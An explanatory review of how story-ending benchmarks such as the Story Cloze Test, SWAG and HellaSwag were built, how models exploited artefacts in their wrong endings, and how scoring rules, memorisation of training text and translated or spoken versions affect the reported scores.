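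| Premise contains E | Either | False | True |

Every row and every column contains all three answers, so a system that receives only one of the sentences can't do better than chance by using the code word in it. A system that receives both sentences can use the two code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

They then found a weaker version of this problem in the real SNLI data. A model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had missed. For example, the word "camera" led it to correctly label "The young boy is crying" as false. Children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling, though the presence of a camera doesn't rule out crying.

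The Story Cloze Test may contain shortcuts of this kind between the fourth sentence and the ending. For example, a system might learn to reject an ending in which a character no longer wants something mentioned in the fourth sentence. This shortcut uses part of the story, so an ending-only score wouldn't reveal it, but using it would hardly amount to understanding the story. Such shortcuts could account for some of the 9.5 points that BERT gained from the stories. The pair of openings for Karen wouldn't rule them out either, because a reader could connect an unpaid debt in the fourth sentence to "hated" without reading the first three.

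Researchers still use the original endings. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on models that learn from speech, uses spoken versions of the stories and describes the human-written wrong endings as a test of "causal, temporal, and discourse-level understanding". Unlike the evaluations of 2017, many current ones don't train the model on labelled endings. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, for example, uses a translated version of the test and counts the ending whose tokens have the higher average log-likelihood as the model's choice. A model tested this way hasn't learned from the validation set how these particular workers wrote wrong endings, so 72% is not the right score to compare it with. It may still prefer endings that are likelier in general, and a strong model could be much better at recognising those than the simple one that scored 54.6% in 2017. The fairest comparison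 is with the same model's choices when it isn't given the story.

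## Attempts to remove the shortcuts: new endings and machine-written endings

Once researchers knew that the endings alone could reveal the answers, they tried two repairs. In the first, people still wrote the wrong endings, but in a different way. In the second, a language model wrote them, and researchers discarded those that a classifier could detect. Both repairs weakened the clues without removing them.

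### New endings for the Story Cloze Test

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, first examined how the original right and wrong endings differed. Besides the differences in negation and names that others had noticed, they found that "pizza" was common in wrong endings, perhaps because writers replaced something in the right ending with the first ordinary object that came to mind.

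The team then built EndingReg, a simple classifier that uses only the endings. It scored 71.5% on the original test, about the same as earlier endings-only systems. It scored 50.3% using just length, sentiment and grammatical complexity, but 69.7% using short sequences of words. Most of the clues it could use were therefore in the wording, which is hard for a writer to control.

For a new version of the test, Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In the first, one person wrote both endings, as before, but the endings now had to stay on the story's subject, differ by no more than two words in length and, where possible, have a similar tone. In the second, a new worker received the complete story and edited its last sentence until the story no longer made sense. The worker could not insert "not", and the edited sentence had to make sense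 on its own and stay within three words of the original length.

EndingReg scored 70.9% on the endings written with extra instructions and 69.5% on the edited ones, so the instructions hardly helped and restricting writers to edits helped only slightly more. The team chose the edited endings and put them through much the same three-person check as the original items. This produced Story Cloze Test v1.5, which has 1,571 validation items and 1,571 test items.

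EndingReg scored 64.4% on the finished test, five points lower than before the human check. The check may have removed some of the clues, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. EndingReg's advantage over guessing was about a third smaller than on the original test. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that 64.4% was still high for a system that ignored the story.

The score of cogcomp, the best system on the original test when the team began, changed much more, falling from 77.6% to 60.8%, below EndingReg's. Cogcomp judges endings by how well they fit the story's events, mood and topic. Sharma and colleagues concluded that it had relied on clues in the original endings instead of understanding the stories. They were probably at least partly right, because the new items were not harder for every method; a simple comparison of word vectors improved from 53.9% to 59.4%.

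### What BERT scored on both versions

A year later, *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* tested its BERT-based system on both versions, removing or rearranging parts of the story.

| What the system received | Original test | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Endings and whole story | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| Endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| Without the first sentence | 90.0% | 81.9% |
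| Without the second sentence | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Without the third sentence | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| Without the fourth sentence | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| Story sentences in reverse | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| Story sentences in random order | 89.3% | 78.7% |

BERT's ending-only score fell by more than 11 points, to 69.1%, so the new endings contained fewer clues that BERT could use, too. But 69.1% is higher than EndingReg's 64.4%, so BERT, a stronger system, found clues that Sharma's classifier had missed. Adding the story raised BERT's score by about 13 points on the new version, compared with 9.5 on the original. But it eliminated a slightly smaller share of the errors BERT made without the story, 42% instead of 49%.

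The new endings also did not change how much of the story the system needed. Removing any one of the first three sentences changed the score on version 1.5 by at most 0.2 points, while removing the fourth lowered it by about seven points, much as on the original test.

The 3.2-point drop for random order is doubtful evidence for the paper's conclusion that version 1.5 tests the order of events better than the original. Reversing the story disrupts the order just as thoroughly, yet it lowered the score by only about half a point. A more likely explanation is that reversal always puts the fourth sentence in the same place, where the system can learn to find it, whereas shuffling varies its position.

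### Adversarial filtering, step by step

A machine could write the wrong endings to avoid the clues people leave, but machine-written sentences have recognisable patterns of their own. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) proposed adversarial filtering in *SWAG* to deal with these patterns. The team included Roy Schwartz, who had helped uncover the clues in the Story Cloze Test.

SWAG's items come from pairs of consecutive captions for video clips. The system receives the first caption and the opening words of the second, usually a subject such as "He", then chooses among four ways to finish the sentence. The right ending is the one in the real caption. For the wrong ones, an LSTM trained on novels and video captions wrote 1,023 candidates per item, and adversarial filtering chose nine of them:

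1. Assign nine of the candidates to each item as its current wrong endings.
2. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the training items to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In each test item, find the wrong endings that the classifier rates as less realistic than the real ending. These are the ones it has detected.
5. Replace two of them with unused candidates that the classifier rates as more realistic than the ones they replace.
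6. Return to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

Suppose a caption describes Omar sitting in a rowing boat, and in the real continuation he leans out to grab his hat. The classifier scores this ending 0.70 for realism. It scores the fake ending "rows the hat into his mouth" lower, at 0.40, so the program replaces it with an unused candidate, "holds the oars with a lake", which scores 0.85. The program repeats this over many splits of the data, and the classifier always scores items it hasn't trained on, so any pattern it can still use must hold across the dataset.

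These steps don't check whether the machine-written endings are actually wrong. A sensible ending would easily fool the classifier, so people have to check the results. SWAG's workers saw the real ending with five of the nine remaining machine-written endings, picked the best and second-best, and labelled each ending likely, unlikely or gibberish. They labelled a third of the machine-written endings likely. The team normally kept an item if the worker ranked the real ending first or second, and dropped machine-written endings that ranked above it or were gibberish.

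The classifier combined four small models that used features of style, such as sentence length, short word sequences and the pattern of common words. Its accuracy fell from around 60% to nearly chance during the filtering. In the finished dataset of 113,000 questions, five people voting together got 88% right on a sample of 100. The best system got 59.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

In one item that this system got wrong, someone pours raw egg batter into a pan. The right ending is that he lifts the pan and moves it around, but the system chose the ending in which he drops "the tiny pan onto a plate". In another option, he stirs the dough into a kite, which a reader can reject without knowing about the egg batter.

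At release, the best system given only the endings scored about 43%, so the filter had not removed every clue. Zellers and colleagues warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", because their filter targeted only features of style.

### How BERT solved SWAG

BERT appeared within months of SWAG and scored over 86%, close to the human result. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how it did so well by training and testing it on altered versions of the SWAG items. BERT scored 86.7% on the intact items and 74.8% with the endings alone. When they kept the context but shuffled the words within each ending, the score fell by less than ten points. With no context and shuffled endings, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly above the best earlier system's score on the intact items.

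BERT could therefore answer most items by recognising the kinds of words that machine-written endings contained. To see whether a better filter would have prevented this, the team used BERT as the classifier and ran the procedure again on video captions. With endings from SWAG's LSTM, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the LSTM produced too few convincing endings for the filter to choose from. With endings from GPT, OpenAI's first large language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

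### HellaSwag

HellaSwag uses GPT to write wrong endings and BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, to filter them. It draws on video captions again and adds passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to instructions. In one item about what drivers should do at a red light, a wrong ending tells them to stop for no more than two seconds. The words suit the topic, but anyone who understands traffic lights can see the mistake.

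BERT's accuracy on WikiHow fell to about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three, since longer machine-written endings are more likely to contain a detectable mistake. Longer endings also help people spot the machine-written ones. The team settled on two sentences, which they called a "Goldilocks" zone because people notice the mistakes but BERT often fails to detect them.

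The captions were less successful at first. People chose the real ending only 60% of the time, presumably because many of GPT's short endings were reasonable. Over several rounds, workers marked realistic wrong endings and the team replaced them, then kept the contexts people agreed on most. Human accuracy rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy rose too, so some of the items it had gotten wrong had also been unfair to people.

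| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Video captions | Video captions and WikiHow |
| Writer of the wrong endings | LSTM | GPT |
| Filter | Four small models of style | BERT-Large |
| Human accuracy | 88% | 95.6% |
| Best system at release | 59.2% | 47.3% |
| BERT-Large | 86.7% | 47.3% |

The human scores combine the votes of five people, so they are higher than one person would usually score. On SWAG, individual workers averaged 82.8%.

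BERT-Large scored 49.7% on activities and topics that also appeared in HellaSwag's training items, and 45.0% on new ones. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, although both tests involve choosing what happens next. This supports the team's view that BERT had mostly learned patterns in SWAG's endings. Extrapolating from the models of the time, the team estimated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take a billion hours of training on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved.

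### Hard for one model, or hard to understand?

BERT's low score is not surprising, because the filter had selected wrong endings that BERT could not detect. LAMBADA's filter had caused the same problem. A test made this way is hard for the model used in the filter, whether or not answering requires understanding. *SWAG* had already shown that such a test may not be hard for a different model.

Zellers and colleagues answered that HellaSwag was hard for every model they tried. BERT-Large scored highest, while the best earlier system on SWAG fell from 59% on that dataset to 33% on HellaSwag. But the other models were weaker than BERT, so their low scores don't show how a stronger model would score.

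The team examined this by making trial versions of the WikiHow items with weaker filters and no human check. BERT-Large scored 63% on items filtered by BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters, and about 41% on comparable items it had filtered itself. They concluded that using a model stronger than the filter was "not enough to solve the task". In these trials, though, the choice of filtering model accounted for about 22 points of the difficulty.

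The HellaSwag paper argued more broadly that no single dataset should be the final test. When a model solves HellaSwag, researchers should build a new version, using the latest models to write and filter the endings. They should call the task solved only when they can no longer make a version that is hard for machines. Sharma and colleagues also wanted the Story Cloze Test to change over time, and suggested keeping future versions hidden so that nobody could tune a system to the clues in them.

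Replacing tests is a sensible response to high scores because it treats each test as provisional, but it doesn't answer the objection about low scores. The filter keeps machine-written endings that a classifier can't tell from human writing, and detecting machine writing is a different skill from knowing what happens next. A model could understand a recipe and still fail to notice that a machine wrote one of the endings, or it could spot the machine's writing without understanding the recipe.

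The method also works only if the model writing the endings makes mistakes that people can see. As language models improve, more of their "wrong" endings will be sensible continuations, as many of GPT's captions already were in 2019. People will then have to discard most of the endings, and the few that remain may be unusual in ways that give new clues to the answer. Researchers also increasingly have to rebuild their tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years.

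### The 2025 audit

Researchers used HellaSwag for years without replacing it. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 validation items for faults, and told it which answer was marked correct. Most people use the validation items as the test set because the real test answers are private.

| Fault reported by Claude | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
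|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question text | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| At least one nonsensical wrong ending | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending as good as the right one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Every ending implausible | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| A different ending is better | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Claude found only 4.9% of items free of faults. This figure rests on one model's judgements, some stricter than others. Chizhov and colleagues mention an earlier check in which Edwin Chen found errors in 36% of 300 items. They also blame GPT for the ungrammatical captions, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings, and the question text came from the original captions.

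People were supposed to find the wrong endings ridiculous, so a nonsensical one isn't necessarily a fault, but it is when the nonsense is obvious without the question, as with stirring dough into a kite. To see how often this happened, Chizhov and colleagues removed the question text and tested the models again. For captions, they kept the opening words of the sentence to be completed.

On average, models made the same choice 68% of the time with and without the question. When the question was replaced with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, eight small models kept between 55% and 71% of their original choices, or 64% on average. Many of the unchanged choices were wrong, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

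Chizhov and colleagues concluded that the question "does not play a decisive role" in about 68% of cases. That goes too far. A perfect reader who gets every item right with the question, and 70% right without it, will make the same choice at least 70% of the time while using the question throughout. Accuracy with and without the question is more informative. It follows from the proportions of right and wrong choices that the paper reports:

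| Model | With question | Without question | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion, by log-likelihood | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen 2.5, choosing from a list | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, by log-likelihood | 87% | 65% | 74% |
| OLMo 2, choosing from a list | 86% | 50% | 50% |

All of these models scored much higher without the question than the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised the larger models' scores by at least 22 points, but it raised Llama's by 15 and Pythia's by only nine, so a small model's HellaSwag score depends heavily on how well it recognises sensible text.

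Different models found the same clues. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of items correctly without the question. If they had been guessing independently, all ten would have been right on only about one item in a million. The systems that exposed the Story Cloze Test's shortcuts had been trained on labelled endings from the test, but these models needed only ordinary language modelling to find the clues.

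### GoldenSwag

GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset released with the audit, has 1,525 items, or 15% of the original. Filtering removed 4,064 items for faulty question text and another 1,975 for ungrammatical wrong endings. It also removed items with several good answers and items whose endings differed greatly in length. The last step removed 1,076 items that at least seven of the audit's ten models had answered correctly without the question. Of the remaining items, 98.2% come from WikiHow.

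On GoldenSwag, the larger models scored higher than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones scored lower. Without the question, the smaller models fell below 25%, but their scores were bound to fall because GoldenSwag leaves out the items that these same models could answer without the question. As with adversarial filtering, testing for remaining clues requires a model that took no part in the selection. Some clues probably do remain, because the cleaning kept items with nonsensical wrong endings as long as the grammar was correct.

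### HellaSwag in 2026

The strongest systems now match human scores. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports 95.5% on all 10,042 HellaSwag validation items, level with the human score from 2019. LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* page lists scores for 51 models, ranging from 78.9% to 99.1%. The top score comes from a test that the internet company Cloudflare ran itself.

A score of 99.1% is hard to reconcile with the audit. If Cloudflare used the full validation set, its model missed only about 90 items. Claude disagreed with the official answer on 370, so the model must have given the official answer on at least 280 of the items Claude disputed. Either Claude misjudged most of those 280, or the model has learned which answers are scored as correct, even when another is better.

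*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares five large models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They score between 88.9% and 90.9% after seeing ten solved examples. Many items have a second good answer, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model understands more.

HellaSwag is still useful to people who build small models, because these models often get similar scores on harder tests. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), five models of about 1.7 billion parameters all scored close to 25% on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. That is the score expected from guessing. On HellaSwag they ranged from 51.4% to 57.8%, a spread well beyond the margin of error. The HellaSwag scores are adjusted for the length of each ending. Without the adjustment, they ranged from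 40.2% to 44.2%.

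## How a model's answer is read off, and how memorised text distorts it

The tester needs a rule for turning a model's probabilities into a choice of ending, and the common rules can produce different choices from the same model. For example, adjusting for the length of the endings raised some small models' HellaSwag scores by more than ten points without any change to the models. A model that has memorised a story can score well under any of these rules.

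### Four scoring rules

The simplest rule takes the ending with the highest total log-likelihood after the story:

total = ln P(ending | story) = Σ ln P(token | story, earlier tokens of the ending)

Because this rule favours short endings, many testers divide by length:

per token = total / number of tokens in the ending

This creates a different bias. In a stock phrase, the first few words make the rest almost certain, so the average is high whatever the story was about. To correct for that, a tester can subtract the log-likelihood that the ending has without the story:

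gain = ln P(ending | story) − ln P(ending)

The gain is the PMI between story and ending, which Schwartz and colleagues used on the Story Cloze Test in 2017.

The remaining rule resembles an exam. The tester puts the lettered endings in the prompt, asks which one is right, and compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token:

choose A if P("A" | story, lettered endings, question) > P("B" | story, lettered endings, question)

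Suppose a model has been given Omar's story up to the point where he falls into the lake. The example below uses three endings instead of the usual two so that more of the rules can pick different endings. All the numbers are invented.

| Ending | Tokens | Total | Per token | Without the story | Gain | Probability of its letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. He swam home. | 4 | −10.0 | −2.5 | −13.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
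| B. Lena held out an oar and pulled him back on board. | 12 | −24.0 | −2.0 | −42.0 | 18.0 | 0.65 |
| C. They all lived happily ever after. | 7 | −10.5 | −1.5 | −11.0 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The total selects ending A, which is short but contradicts the opening. The average per token selects the fairy-tale formula. The gain selects the rescue, because this story makes it far more likely than it would otherwise be. The letters also select the rescue in this example.

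The gain has its own bias. Much of it comes from words such as "Lena" and "oar", which are rare in general but unsurprising in a story about Lena rowing a boat. "Lena hit him with an oar" would benefit from the same words.

### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out another problem with using the total. A model divides its probability among all possible strings, including different wordings of the same answer. One of their questions is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". The right option can then score lower than a wrong one just because the wrong one is a more common phrase.

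Models are poor at estimating how likely a sentence is with nothing before it, so Holtzman and colleagues recommended a version of the gain that uses each answer's probability after a short lead-in suited to the task. For a question about why a bar closed, the lead-in is just "because".

To test whether competition between wordings explained the low scores, researchers reversed the questions in COPA, a test of causes and effects. The original version compares how likely "it was crowded" and "it was 3am" are to follow "The bar closed because". The reversed version compares how likely "the bar closed" is to follow each reason. Because the model scores the same string both times, different wordings can't compete. GPT-3 chose the crowd in the original version and the late hour in the reversed one.

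Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the "primary cause" of the total's disadvantage, but their results support this only weakly. Reversing the questions raised the total's accuracy for four of the eight models they tested, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Its average accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.7%, still below the gain's average of 74.8% on the original questions. Reversed sentences can sound less natural, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Still, the gain probably helps in other ways too, such as by removing the advantage of endings that are common after any story.

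Whatever the reason, the choice of rule made a large difference on the Story Cloze Test. Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 without training them on any labelled endings:

| GPT-3 parameters | Ending alone | Total | Per token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 50.9% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 73.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.4% | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| 13 billion | 52.0% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 79.9% |
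| 175 billion | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

The smallest model scored about as well under the gain rule as a model nearly five times its size did under the total rule. Comparing papers that used different rules could therefore be badly misleading. The gain's advantage over the per-token average shrank from 4.8 points for the smallest model to 0.9 for the largest.

The table also compares scores with and without the story, which the early Story Cloze papers could not do for models of this kind. Without the story, classifiers trained on labelled endings scored 72%, but GPT-3 scored about 52% when it ranked the endings by their total probability after the lead-in. Adding the story raised the largest model's score under this rule by 27 points, so the model clearly used it. However, the ending-only figures rely on the rule that length affects most. Holtzman and colleagues didn't report an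 ending-only score for GPT-3 based on the average per token, which might have picked up more of the artefacts.

A different rule did best on HellaSwag. The largest GPT-3 scored 77.2% with the average per token, 57.6% with the total and 53.5% with the gain. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's machine-written endings are often odd on their own, so a model can reject them without using the context. The gain subtracts this information. The highest-scoring rule on a test may therefore be the one that makes best use of the test's shortcuts.

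Asking the model for the letter of an option avoids competition between wordings, but the model must be able to follow the format. In the 2025 audit of HellaSwag, choosing from a list helped one large model but slightly hurt another. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) notes that small models often struggle when the prompt lists the options, so for some of its tests it added a version where the model continues the text directly. It reports only the best-scoring format for each model, which shows every model at its best but hides how much the format matters.

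A tester can also let the model write its own ending. In *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026), a new kind of language model and several older ones completed 200 Story Cloze openings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the results without being told which model had written each one. The new model won more than 70% of its comparisons with GPT-2 XL on coherence and on common-sense reasoning. The win rate ranks the two models but doesn't show how often either wrote a good ending.

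### Story Cloze scores since GPT-3

In 2019, a system based on BERT reached 90.1% after training on labelled endings. A year later, GPT-3 came within seven points of that without such training when scored by the average per token, OpenAI's usual rule for that model. In October 2026, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* used the same rule on English items from the test and reported 82.7% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 85.0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-2-2B therefore does about as well as GPT-3 did, with less than 2% of its parameters.

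These are small models from 2024, so their scores don't show how well the strongest systems of 2026 would do. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better reading, because developers now train small models on far more text than before, and the Story Cloze Test has been in circulation since 2016.

### How stories get into training data

A model may answer from memory if its training data contains test items or the texts they were made from. This is called contamination, and it is a particular risk for tests made from books. The training data of several language models includes Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. BERT's developers used BookCorpus, supposedly a set of free books by unpublished authors, but it also contains *Fifty Shades of Grey* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*.

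A developer who left every book out of a model's training data would still collect passages from books on the web. For their paper *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) searched for ten-word strings from novels. Besides complete copies, they found passages from copyrighted novels in Goodreads reviews and quotation lists, and in study guides and revision quizzes.

Developers can search their own training data for test items, as OpenAI did with the Children's Book Test. Outsiders can do this only if the data is open, and otherwise have to test the model itself.

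Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the same calculation that scores an ending. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is minute for ordinary prose. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 0.9, the whole string would have a probability of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

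They moved this window through 200 books from Books3, ten characters at a time, and tested 14 models. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel almost completely, and could reproduce nearly all of the *Harry Potter* novel from its first few words. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that some commercial models can also reproduce almost entire books.

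Suppose the model had memorised Omar's story with ending B and gave each of that ending's 12 tokens a probability of 0.9. The ending's total would rise from −24 to 12 × ln 0.9 ≈ −1.3, its average per token to −0.1 and its gain to about 41. All three rules would now select the right ending, whether or not the model could have worked it out. The gain is meant to isolate what the story contributes, but here the story only prompts the model to reproduce the memorised ending.

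### The name cloze

Chang and colleagues wanted to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorised. OpenAI didn't give outsiders the models' word probabilities, so the researchers used a cloze task. A comprehension test needs gaps that a reader can fill from the context, but they chose gaps that the context doesn't help to fill, so that a correct answer would be evidence of memory.

*Speak, Memory* tests models on 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage is 40 to 60 tokens long and has one character's name removed and no other names in it. For example, the missing name in "Stay gold, ____, stay gold", from *The Outsiders*, is "Ponyboy". The researchers told the models to guess even when unsure. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got none right.

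GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* book and 57% in *1984*, but these books were exceptions. It averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923, 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, 3.3% on bestsellers and less than 2% on a set of novels by Black authors. BERT scored close to zero on almost every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which is consistent with that book's presence in BookCorpus.

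The score for *Alice* probably overstates how much of the text GPT-4 had memorised. A model that recognises the book and answers "Alice" every time will usually be right, because she is in nearly every scene. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, reduced this problem by balancing the names when they sampled passages from 20 novels. They also asked models to name the author and title of each passage. They used the English originals, published translations into three languages, and new machine translations into six languages in which they could find no published version. GPT-4o's scores were:

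| Passages | Author and title identified | Missing name restored |
|---|---|---|
| English originals | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translations | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translations | 69.4% | 6.3% |

The models' accuracy on the missing names was close to zero for books published in 2024, which they were unlikely to have seen. This is good evidence that the other scores depended on memory.

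The two columns show that GPT-4o recognised most of the English passages but restored fewer than half of the names, so a low name-cloze score doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen a book. The last row shows that a model that knows a text can still recognise it after it is translated into a new language. But much of this recognition depended on names. When Srivastava and colleagues removed the character's name from the new translations, the average share of passages that models could identify fell from 36.5% to 6.7%.

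Memorising a book doesn't necessarily improve all of a model's answers about it. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to date novels from 250-word passages. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. They also asked how much time passes within each passage, which requires reading the passage itself. GPT-4's estimates correlated with human judgements at 0.50 for the highest-scoring tenth and 0.27 for the lowest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The correlations were almost the same (0.47 against 0.46) when they compared the top and bottom fifths.

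The danger of distortion is greater when a cloze test is made from a famous novel, because the model may have memorised the missing text. Test makers can avoid this by using unpublished stories.

### Story Cloze in other languages

Researchers now use the Story Cloze Test mostly in translated and spoken forms. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) had professionals translate the original validation set into ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Basque, to create XStoryCloze. Each language has 1,511 test items. Their largest model, with 7.5 billion parameters, averaged 65.4% accuracy with no solved examples in the prompt and 66.5% with four.

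Because the items correspond exactly, a tester can compare a model's performance across languages. Llama-3.1-8B scored 85.0% in English and 68.0% in Hindi. But Lin and colleagues warn that translated tests can contain artefacts that make models look better at transferring skills between languages than they are. They also translated the 2016 items, not the later version with fewer clues in the endings, so a typical wrong ending such as "Karen hated her roommate" is still typical after translation.

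### Spoken Story Cloze

Some language models learn from recordings instead of text. To test them, *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) introduced two versions of the Story Cloze Test read by a synthetic voice. One keeps the original wrong endings, and the other replaces each with a random ending from another story. *Baichuan-Audio* (2025) added a Chinese version, made by machine translation with the English names replaced by Chinese ones.

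| | Original wrong endings | Random wrong endings |
|---|---|---|
| People listening | 79.9% | 90.2% |
| Best speech model of Hassid and colleagues | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| *GSLM2*, 1.2 billion parameters | 57.6% | 84.5% |
| Text model of the same size, trained on transcripts | 54.6% | 89.2% |
| *GSLM2*, 6.5 billion parameters | 63.2% | 90.5% |

The larger model in *GSLM2*, from November 2026, matches the human score with random wrong endings, but the comparison isn't quite fair to people. Hassid and colleagues had listeners rate both versions of each story from 1 to 5, and counted an answer as correct only if the right version got the higher rating. A tie therefore counted as wrong, but a model's two scores are almost never equal.

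With the original wrong endings, the same model scores 27 points lower, although the stories and right endings haven't changed. A model can often reject a random ending by matching the topic, but not an ending about the same characters. Working from sound is probably not the main obstacle, because the text model trained on transcripts also scored close to chance on the original wrong endings. Those transcripts came from 60,000 hours of audiobooks, which is far less text than GPT-3 was trained on.

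The scoring rule matters for speech models too. *GSLM2* averages log-likelihood over short units of sound, as other testers do over tokens. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) argues that a score for the whole recording poorly reflects how a speech model uses the nearby context. On another test, its alternative scoring methods led to substantially different conclusions about the same models.

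### Removing narrative features from a model

The October 2026 study of narrative mechanisms used XStoryCloze to test what happens when a model loses the parts of its internal activity that respond to stories. To find those parts, the researchers gave Gemma and Llama thousands of passages, each rated for how strongly it involved characters, a sequence of events and an imaginable world. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activity into many separate features, each active on only some texts. They selected the features whose activity correlated with the ratings at 0.5 or more, which gave 2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama.

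Next they switched these features off and tested the models again. For comparison, they switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen features, repeating this ten times. The table shows how many more points a model lost without its narrative features than without random ones.

| | English | Russian | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

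All four of Gemma's losses were statistically significant, but Llama's was significant only in English. The passages used to find the features were in English, so Llama may use different features for stories in other languages. Switching off the narrative features also hurt performance more than removing random features did on questions about personal blog stories, but not on elementary science questions.

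The results are evidence that these features help the models choose endings, but weaker evidence that the features represent characters and events. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often mention punctuation and the ends of sentences, and one feature in Gemma with this kind of description had a correlation of 0.86 with the story ratings. The random sets had the same number of features as the narrative sets but were not matched for how active the features were, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more active features.

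The study didn't test the altered models on the endings alone, so it's unclear whether they became worse at using the story or only at recognising typical endings.

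## Writing one missing passage freely

The scoring rules described so far compare existing endings. In infilling, the model writes the missing text itself, with context on both sides of the gap. There are no distractors, so the model can't score points by noticing how people or machines write wrong endings. But there is also no single right answer, because many passages can fill the same gap.

A model can still use low-effort strategies. It can write a line like "Omar would never forget that day," which fits at the end of almost any story about Omar, or repeat something already in the story. The tester needs a scoring method that gives little credit for either.

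### How models learn to fill a gap

A left-to-right model can use the text after a gap only if that text comes before the answer in its input. *Enabling Language Models to Fill in the Blanks* (Donahue, Lee and Liang, 2020) rearranges the training examples to put it there. "She ate leftover pasta for lunch" becomes "She ate ____ for ____", followed by a separator and the two answers, "leftover pasta" and "lunch", each with a marker at its end. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text on both sides of each blank now comes before the answers. It also writes the second answer after the first, so it can make them agree.

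They trained a small version of GPT-2 this way on ROCStories, the five-sentence stories behind the Story Cloze Test, and measured its perplexity on missing sentences:

perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 15.6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15.6 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

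| Text the model could use | Starting from GPT-2 | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gap only | 18.3 | 36.0 |
| After the gap only | 27.1 | 35.1 |
| Both sides | 15.6 | 26.7 |

Models did best when they used the text on both sides of the gap. To use only the text after the gap, a model had to read and write backwards. GPT-2 had never done this, which probably explains its high perplexity of 27.1 in that setting. For models trained from scratch, the text after the gap was about as useful as the text before it.

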